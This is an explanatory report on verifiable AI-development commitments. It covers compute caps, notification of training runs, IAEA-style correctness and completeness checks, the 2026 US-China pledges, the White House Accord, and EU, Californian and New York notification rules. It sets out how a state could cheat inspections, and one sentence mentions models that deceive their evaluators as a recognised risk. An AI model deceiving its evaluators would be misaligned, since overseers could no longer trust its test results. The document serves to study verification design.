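# Verifiable commitments for AI development: notification, inspection, and whether pledges should depend on them

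## Pledges, notices, inspections and the computing they concern

A verifiable commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise by a government or company about how it will develop AI, worded so that others can gather evidence of whether the promise is kept. Interest in such commitments comes largely from the prospect of agreements between rival states to limit or slow work on the most capable systems. A state that holds back alone may fall behind its rival and gain little safety, since a dangerous system built abroad can also do harm at home. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that rivals might therefore cooperate only if each can check the other. Arms control supplies much of the vocabulary and some of the methods for such checks.

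### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Making one requires specialised chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling, and connect them so that they can work on a single task. In the field, "compute" refers both to this computing capacity and to the calculations done with it.

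The central step is the training run. A model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which start out close to random. During the run, the chips repeatedly feed data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers, each counted as one FLOP. Baker and colleagues call AI development "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they noted that by early 2025 the leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips.

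Developers then train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as examples of good answers or problems whose solutions a program can score. This later training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. It can also make the model considerably more capable, so anyone writing a rule about training has to decide whether to count it.

The last stage is use, which engineers call inference, when chips run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and use compete for the same equipment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety, so a chip assigned to one is unavailable to the others. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* (2026) of verification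 methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international agreement to halt AI development. An inspector therefore cannot determine what chips are being used for just by counting them.

### Why proposals concentrate on computing

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and electricity as well as chips. Baker and colleagues compare these resources by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. Algorithms and datasets take up almost none, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Electricity requires power stations, but these supply everyone. High-end AI chips are specific to large-scale AI and take up considerable space, so a verifier who tracks them has less reason to look into unrelated business.

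Chips are also countable, and few firms make them. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the scientists' own views and not those of the United Nations. An owner can also deny chips to others, which is much harder to do with an algorithm once it has spread. This makes computing a possible means of enforcement, but also makes it politically contested.

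Governments worry about what a model can do, and MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for that. Better algorithms get more from the same chips, and manufacturers keep producing more and faster ones, so a forbidden training run becomes easier each year. Baker and colleagues accept that controls on computing cannot keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while others prepare defences against them. They also concede that dangerous uses of a frontier model might not need large-scale computing, and most of the methods they describe would miss small-scale use.

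### From a pledge to an inspection

Suppose an invented state, Norland, announces that it will do no training runs above a set size. This is a *pledge*, or declaratory commitment, meaning a public promise that names no evidence others could use to check it. A rival state therefore has no way of knowing whether Norland is sincere.

Norland could go further and publish or hand over a *declaration*, its own statement of which data centres it has, how many chips it holds and which training runs it conducts. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use because declarations of use are far more sensitive. Under their scheme, a declaration of use would include the model's weights, training data and code, which a competitor would most like to steal. They want developers to submit this material through technology that lets a verifier run an agreed test on it and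 see only the result.

A *notification* concerns a particular activity. For example, Norland might give notice that one of its companies will begin a run just below the limit in March. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firms that rent out computing confirm the notice before granting access to their machines. Without this confirmation from a second party, a notice, like a declaration, is only Norland's own account of its activities, and the board holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

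In an *on-site inspection*, outsiders enter a facility to compare it with what the state declared. They might count chips and look for signs of tampering. MIRI judges that such visits could start almost immediately with present technology if the parties agree to let inspectors in. *Remote monitoring* relies on instruments or records, with no inspector present. The two overlap in practice, since visiting inspectors may install cameras that keep running after they leave.

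*Verification* is gathering such evidence and judging from it whether a party is keeping its promise. *Enforcement* is what others do about a breach, such as imposing sanctions or resuming their own training. Nuclear practice separates the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, makes findings and reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. According to a US Department of Energy timeline, it did so in 1991 after uncovering a covert weapons programme in Iraq. A finding does not oblige anyone to act, and even good inspections do little to deter a state that expects no response.

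### Correctness and completeness

Suppose Norland declares 40 data centres and reports that none of them has carried out a run above the limit. The declaration is *correct* if everything in it is true, including the locations of the chips and the size of each reported run. It is *complete* if Norland has declared everything it should have. An undeclared forty-first data centre or an unreported run in one of the 40 would make it incomplete. A declaration can therefore be correct even if the forbidden training is happening at a site Norland didn't declare.

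The IAEA came to this distinction through a failure. Its checks historically began with whether a state's reports were correct, and concentrated on declared sites. It then discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared places in some of the states under its full inspection agreements. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency started a programme in 1993 to better verify that reports were complete as well as correct. Its governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspection agreements should cover both, and in 1997 the programme led to a model protocol that gave inspectors additional legal authority.

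Completeness is harder to test than correctness. An inspector can test correctness by comparing a declared figure with what is at the declared address, but testing completeness requires someone to search places the declaration doesn't list, and finding nothing proves little unless the search was a good one. The IAEA has written that it cannot deal with the problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned, which a state that is hiding something has strong reason to withhold. For AI, the difficulty is likely to grow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement policies, concludes that as the facility needed for a given capability shrinks, finding hidden capacity becomes intractable, while controlling known sites remains feasible because each chip there has its own monitoring.

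### Four tasks and six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues adapt the IAEA's distinction to computing. They assume a "prover", here Norland, that wants to demonstrate compliance, and a "verifier", which could be a rival government or an international body. The verifier has two tasks for Norland's declared computing and two for any undeclared computing.

| Task | What the verifier must establish | How Norland could cheat |
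|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared uses took place as described | It reports a run at half its true size |
| 1B | Declared uses comply with the rule | It truthfully reports a run above the limit and hopes that nobody compares the figures |
| 2A | Declared data centres have no large unreported uses | It trains a model on chips that it lists as idle |
| 2B | No large undeclared data centres or scattered collections of chips exist | It trains a model at a site missing from its list |

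Task 1A corresponds to correctness, and 2A and 2B together to completeness. Task 1B adds a check for honest declarations that describe a breach. For Norland's promise, this means comparing a number with a limit. If Norland had promised not to train any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, 1B would require testing the model itself, and the science of such tests is immature.

If all four claims hold, compliance follows, except that Norland could commit violations under several headings that are each too small to notice but add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task lower than the threshold in the rule, perhaps at half. Some promises need fewer tasks. A cap on how many chips a state owns requires only 2B, since nobody has to know what the chips do. For a limit on training like Norland's, the verifier has to establish how much computing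 went into development and then examine that part closely, but it doesn't need to examine the details of customer service.

A state that intends to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. With invented figures, a verifier who would catch 95% of breaches under tasks 1A, 1B and 2A but only 30% of hidden data centres has roughly a 30% chance of catching a state that weighs its odds. Engineers have begun to use these labels to describe what their tools cover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, offers evidence for 1A and 2A and places 2B entirely outside its scope.

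Six largely independent layers of evidence could serve these tasks: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, fully developed, would cover all four tasks, so using several would provide redundancy. The layers may be less independent in practice, however. The taps and sensors both depend on separate computers that the two sides trust to analyse the results. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on the people who know about a breach, so a small, loyal group could defeat both at once.

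The layers also differ in readiness. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much. They also think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until they have been researched and tested much more. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further trials before the two governments could agree on any of them.

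### How much doubt, and how late

None of this produces certainty. After sixty years of inspections, the IAEA states that it cannot give absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" instead. Its planners set a target for each kind of check, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of a given amount of material within a given time. Some of these targets are modest. The IAEA glossary's example for counting and checking fresh reactor fuel is a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might find 90% confidence in a party's compliance sufficient. No technical argument can settle the required level of confidence, so each government has to weigh the harm from a missed breach against the expense and intrusion of closer inspection, and two governments may well choose differently.

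Checks can also raise false alarms. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, checking 300 honest workloads would raise about three alarms. Even if the check also caught one real breach, most of the alarms would be false, and a government that treated each one as proof would wreck the agreement without good reason. Baker and colleagues therefore propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious site more closely, then demands more intrusive access, and in an extreme case asks for the chips to be switched off while the inquiry continues.

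Detection also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Nuclear inspectors need to check more often when the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb, is shorter. The IAEA estimates it at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A forbidden training run that takes months leaves some time to discover it. Once the run ends, it is too late to stop the training, and the owner can copy and hide the resulting file.

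Gan applies the same idea to a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The response window is the time a country has to act after the other begins to advance in secret. In the model, both sides keep adding chips during the pause and computing capacity doubles every six months, so a secret effort that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in. As the window shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. The inputs are assumptions, and the cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the secrets a country might expose to inspectors. If that cost were halved, cooperation could last until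 month 31.8, and if it were doubled, cooperation could not begin.

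## Turning a broad pledge into a claim that can be checked

Norland's promise to keep its training runs below a set size already contains a number, so an inspector has something to measure. The promises that the United States and China exchanged in the autumn of 2026 contain no number of that kind, and several of their main terms have no agreed meaning. Before anyone can check a promise, its wording has to settle seven points:

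1. whom it binds
2. which objects or acts it covers
3. how much of them it allows
4. when it starts and ends
5. what evidence each party must supply
6. who may see that evidence
7. what the others may do after a breach

The quantity can be zero, or a plain yes or no, as in a promise to release no model before an outside test, as long as two honest people with the same evidence would reach the same answer.

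A badly chosen answer to the first point can make a rule much weaker. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators may then inspect its training data and algorithms. A company that trained a powerful model in the same way but kept it for its own engineers would seem to fall outside those rules.

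A guilty party may keep the inspectors out. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal as a breach, so the verifier has to prove only the refusal. They also note that others can presume an uncooperative state is hiding a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

### The September statements

After Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited President Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, the two governments published separate accounts of the talks, both quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), a security-policy publication. According to the Chinese account, "AI must be kept under human control". According to the American account, the two countries agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

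The sentence on human control settles at most one of the seven points, since it presumably binds the two states. "Control" could mean that a person approves each action a system takes, that someone can switch the system off, or only that a government has authority over the company that owns it. "AI" covers both spam filters and frontier models. Because both terms are so broad, a state's own officials could not say with confidence whether they were keeping the promise.

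A promise to talk is easier to check, though it restrains nobody. In the American account, the next exchange was due no later than November 2026, and the two governments will at least know whether their delegations met. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Chinese-language news report, both sides confirmed 27 November as the date, after a first round in September led by Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It isn't publicly clear whether the November session took place or what it produced.

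Expectations for the US-China AI dialogue were modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Each side could exchange practices without running the tests. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Negotiators could write such a duty as a rule that a developer either meets or doesn't.

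The incident channel needs a clearer definition of what it covers. Caixin, describing the agreement in Chinese, says the channel is for "AI-related incidents", while the American text says "SI incidents". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the two governments may well mean the same thing. But superintelligence literally means a system far beyond human ability, so an official who didn't want to report a cyberattack by an ordinary model could argue that the channel doesn't cover it.

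The US and Chinese governments also have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that designated contacts, an agreed way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. The newspaper notes that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sketches a fuller arrangement in which a coordinating group works with subgroups that have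 named lead agencies, and the two sides consult and review what happened after an incident. If each side names an agency, the other government at least knows whom to ask when a warning fails to arrive.

Even a well-staffed channel between governments can carry only what those governments know. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, several agencies oversee AI, and many of the best technical specialists work at private institutes that have no power to demand access to companies' models. So if a government reports no incidents, it might be because none happened, because a company kept one from the government, or because the government kept one from the other side.

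War on the Rocks argues that none of this amounts to arms control, because it comes with no verification or enforcement. It recommends judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are usually modest steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. That standard seems fairer, because a government can benefit from a telephone line it cannot audit, and a promise may be worth making even if no one can check it.

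### Human beings in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. On American television the next day, Bessent described an agreement about military AI in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

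The first rule would cover the choice of each target, but a general could satisfy the second by approving a campaign once and leaving software to pick the targets for a month. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. "Major" is also undefined, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

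No agreed text exists, so a verifier would have to start from one party's television interview. The agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's words beside a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz.

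### The White House Accord

A promise by American companies is firmer on some of the seven points. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) described provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is clear whom the accord binds, and outsiders could in principle confirm that a company has hired an auditor and formed a committee.

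They would learn much less about what the auditor finds. According to Delo, the signatories pledge to find and fix safety problems but have no duty to notify regulators and no reporting deadlines. If so, a company could discover a serious flaw, take months to fix it and tell no regulator without breaching the accord. A breach also has no legal consequence. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in September 2026.

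The government would also struggle to repeat the companies' tests. Delo puts the main US testing centre's annual budget at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. A separate Trump task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways for companies to report hacks and other incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator.

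### Vague promises and unobservable ones

A pledge is vague if an observer who could see everything that happens inside both states, down to each keystroke, still couldn't decide whether a party had kept it. "AI must be kept under human control" is vague in this way. No number of cameras or inspectors would make it checkable, so the pledge has to be reworded.

Other promises are clear but leave outsiders without evidence of compliance. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. This concerns one identifiable decision, and drafters could make it stricter by requiring two officers to confirm every launch order by hand. The all-seeing observer could then check compliance quickly, but a rival government could not, because the procedure is part of one of a nuclear state's most closely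 guarded systems, and watching it at work might reveal how to disrupt it. Better wording cannot solve that problem, because the rival needs access or monitoring instruments, which neither state is likely to allow.

Many promises are both vague and hard to check. An agreed definition of a serious incident, which negotiators can write themselves, would fix the vagueness of the US-Chinese channel, but it would not reveal an incident that a company concealed. Finding one takes reporting laws, protected informants or intelligence work.

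### Rewriting "we will slow down"

Suppose Norland's government announces, "We will slow down." The natural comparison is with the progress Norland would have made otherwise, which nobody can observe. A laboratory that was about to stall anyway could claim it had slowed down on purpose, and so could one that doubled its spending, by saying it had planned to triple it.

People who favour slowing down mean different things by it. According to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an independent evaluator with an employee's access inside each laboratory, and checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. If it becomes necessary, they would define in advance when automated AI research is likely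 to pose severe risks, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose a halt to dangerous advances, which could be checked by setting training limits in FLOP and tracking the chips.

Norland bases its pledge on computing because inspectors can count chips. Its drafters add one clause at a time. The figures used here are invented. An H100-equivalent is a unit of chip capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

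| Point settled | Norland's wording | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Act | We will train no AI model | New data centres, better algorithms, wider use of existing models |
| Quantity | with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting all later training of the same model, | Any model under the cap, however capable |
| Who | and this binds every company under our law, on machines at home or rented abroad, | Models that a Norland company buys or copies from foreigners |
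| Dates | from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028. | Runs that companies hurry to finish in December 2026 |
| Evidence | We will list every data centre above 1,000 H100-equivalents and keep records of its training runs. | Smaller sites |
| Access | Inspectors from a joint body may examine the records but may not copy models or code. | Direct checks by the public or by independent scientists |
| Breach | If we refuse a visit or exceed the cap, the other party may suspend its own cap after 30 days. | Any penalty beyond losing the other side's restraint |

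The reference to rented machines matters because a company can train on chips that it doesn't own or that are in another country. A cap that applied only to Norland's territory would therefore encourage its companies to train elsewhere. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions covering overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

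The figures also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose one H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second during training. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, so a month of unexplained activity at a site of that size is enough for a breach. A site with 1,000 chips could perform only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the full two years, a quarter of the cap, which is a reason to leave sites of that size off the list. But four such sites working on one model could just reach the cap. The drafters would have to lower the threshold for listing sites or accept that someone must look for groups of small ones.

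With all this in place, Norland can obey every clause and still speed up. Its engineers might find algorithms that halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. A model trained at the cap at the end of 2028 would then be as capable as one that needed 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027. Norland might also use thousands of copies of an existing model for AI research, which is the kind of acceleration that worries Fist and colleagues. The cap would not apply to this because it covers only training. In both cases, an inspector would correctly report full compliance.

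Baker and colleagues point out that even when a verifier has robust evidence that a party complied with a rule based on computing limits or risk-test scores, someone must still determine separately whether compliance addresses the original concern. Their work covers compliance with technical rules and leaves the choice of effective rules to others.

Norland could write a claim closer to its purpose, but the evidence would be harder to get. Amodei's checkpoints target what a model can do, so a developer could not avoid them merely by using a more efficient algorithm that needs fewer chips. But the verifier would then depend on tests of the model, and Chinese official guidance already lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks of advanced AI. Under the plan that Fist and colleagues prefer, someone would have to sort research projects by risk, and companies would have a strong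 incentive to describe their projects as safe. Scher and colleagues combine limits on the scale of training with restrictions on dangerous research, which closes some of the gaps in a cap on computing but again requires someone to decide what counts as dangerous.

A sensible text would probably keep the broad pledge as a statement of purpose and set dates for revising the cap. A rival could then object if Norland kept to the cap but raced ahead by other means, though the objection would rest on argument rather than measurement.

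### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

The paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026 applies this kind of drafting to the US-Chinese setting. Its twelve authors, Chinese and Western, examine how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and then how to verify them. Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. The names suggest different sources of evidence, and each approach could be used to check Norland's cap.

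On a plain reading, oversight means that people with a right of access examine what a developer does. For Norland, these would be the joint inspectors who compare training records with invoices and question staff. Amodei's embedded evaluator would be another example. Oversight suits claims that call for judgement, such as whether a developer tested a model seriously before release, but its value depends on how much the overseers are allowed to see and whether both governments trust them.

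Proof would require the developer to supply technical evidence that others can test without taking anyone's word. Suppose a Norland company declares that it made a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues describe a check in which physically secured chips test whether the declared work can be reproduced, for instance by running parts of it again. If the results match, the inspectors have good reason to believe the company's account of that model, but no assurance that the company declared all its work.

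Infrastructure-based verification would presumably draw on the chips, buildings and networks. Meters and chip counts can show that a data centre did more work than its owner declared, which could expose an unreported run, but they reveal little about what the work was for. Inspectors cannot learn from a power meter whether Norland's engineers tested a model for dangerous abilities, or whether a commander read the machine's recommendation before approving it.

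All of these approaches need people or equipment that both sides accept. A Norland engineer would have good reason to distrust a sensor designed wholly by the rival, because it might also copy secrets, and the rival would distrust one designed wholly in Norland, because it might give false readings in Norland's favor. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how China and the United States could develop verification tools through research that both trust.

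## Notification of large training runs

Norland's drafters gave inspectors the right to read training records, but there is little to read until a run has started. If Norland had a duty to notify, a rival would learn about the run sooner. For example, Norland might give notice that one of its companies will train a language model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s at a named data centre, from 1 March to about 6 May. It might also state the model's purpose and how the company will protect the weights from theft.

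The recipient can immediately compare the run's size with Norland's cap, and inspectors can use the site and dates to decide where and when to visit. The stated purpose is less useful, because a general-purpose model built for customer service can also write software or help with AI research, and the owner can change plans after the run. Inspectors can check that a server room is locked, but they can't verify a promise to test the model before release until the tests take place.

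A domestic regulator may accept much less information than a rival government would want. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notice for a very large model should include the estimated computation in FLOP, to two significant figures, and how the developer arrived at the estimate. The guidelines don't require a site or a start date. Developers send the notice through a confidential channel to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

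Unlike a notice, an incident report is filed after something has gone wrong, such as a theft of weights, and may concern a model that finished training a year earlier. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list notifications and serious-incident reports as separate submissions.

A notice also differs from a request for permission, because Norland's company could start on 1 March whether or not anyone had replied. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require a kind of permission, since developers could not release models above 10²⁶ operations without taking part in government testing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers treaties under which training without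 a licence would be a breach. A compulsory wait would fall between notice and permission. If Norland had to give 60 days' notice, a rival would have time to object but could not forbid the run.

### How big a run is and how long it takes

Norland's figure comes from a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines. It applies to large language models of the standard "dense" kind, in which every parameter helps to process every token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word:

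computing ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six consists of roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The guidelines also offer a method based on the machines:

computing = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

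Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s would need about 66 days to train Norland's model. With 100,000 chips, the run would take about 10.5 days. With 500,000, it would take roughly two days, if the engineers could keep that many chips equally busy.

Because the two formulas use different facts, a recipient can check the figures in a notice against each other. Suppose Norland had declared only 10²⁵ FLOP for the same 16,000 chips and 66 days. The chips would then be running at 11% of their peak. The company might be using them inefficiently, or it might be doing 3.6 times as much training as it declared. The recipient couldn't tell which from the notice, but would know to ask why the declared figure was so low for that many chips and days.

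Estimates made before a training run are rough. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so a run estimated at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use anywhere from 2.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵. This matters most near a limit. A developer could in good faith give notice of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under Norland's cap, and then use 1.04 × 10²⁶, slightly over it. Norland's drafters would therefore need to apply the cap to the total measured after the run and treat the notice as a forecast.

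### The two-week rule in Europe

Norland's model would exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will.

Those two starting points can be weeks or months apart. If the two weeks began only when the running total passed 10²⁵ FLOP, Norland's run would go as follows.

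| Days after the start of training | 16,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Total passes 10²⁵ FLOP | 18 | 3 |
| Training ends | 66 | 10.5 |
| Last day for the notice | 32 | 17 |

The Commission would learn about the run halfway through on the smaller cluster, but on the larger one it could learn six days after the run ended.

The Act's drafters seem to have anticipated part of this problem. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate computing well in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks count from the date of that estimate. A company that made such an estimate six weeks before 1 March would have to give notice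 at least four weeks before the run.

But the Act sets no minimum period between the notice and the run. A company that finished its estimate the day before a ten-day run could give notice after training had ended and still meet the two-week limit, although it would have to explain why it hadn't done so sooner. So under European law, companies will often give notice before training, but this isn't guaranteed. The guidelines also aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

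The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify, and its power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. The duty applies to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly. That would close an important gap, since a developer can use a powerful model for its own research without selling access to it.

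### What American law requires

The United States came closest to requiring advance notice with President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, published in the Federal Register in 2023. The order called on companies to report planned as well as current training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), cloud companies hosting clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. That is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

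President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. His June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for advanced models. Mondaq notes that officials cannot treat the order as authority to require licensing or preclearance.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Starting a large run can therefore bring a company under the law, but the company doesn't have to announce the run. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, its public report on a model is due only by the time it makes the model available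 to others. Training may have ended months earlier.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists the act's main duties as transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The list does not include advance notice of training. WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not when they train models.

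| Law | Threshold | Notice of a training run | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | Serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110, rescinded in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Current and planned training | Very large computing clusters |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | None | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent; large developers also summarise risks from internal use every three months |
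| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | None among its main duties | Safety incidents; transparency reports |

Norland's model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall below all the American thresholds. Of the jurisdictions in the table, only Europe would require notification.

In November 2026, experts advising California's governor recommended that the state require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such checks would make it hard to conduct a large run without the state's knowledge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. After the midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers, it was still unclear what form any effort on AI would take, according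 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

No treaty appears to require one government to tell another about a training run. Ansari's April 2026 survey describes international proposals on computing as conceptual or in early negotiation. The American account of the September talks with China includes a promised channel for incidents but nothing about planned training. The European rule applies across borders only in that a foreign developer may have to notify the European Commission. A Chinese company training a model solely for use in China would probably not have to notify the Commission, and neither the US government nor any international body would be entitled to notice.

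### What a notice is good for

A notice commits the sender to particular figures at a particular time. If Norland declares 16,000 chips for a run and inspectors later find 40,000 working on it, Norland has to explain why its declaration was wrong, and the inspectors don't have to prove what it intended. Without the notice, the company could describe the run afterwards in whatever way fitted the evidence.

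In California, a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The maximum fine for one violation would add less than 1% to that cost. A government that made a false statement might well worry less about a fine than about a rival finding out and dropping its own restraint.

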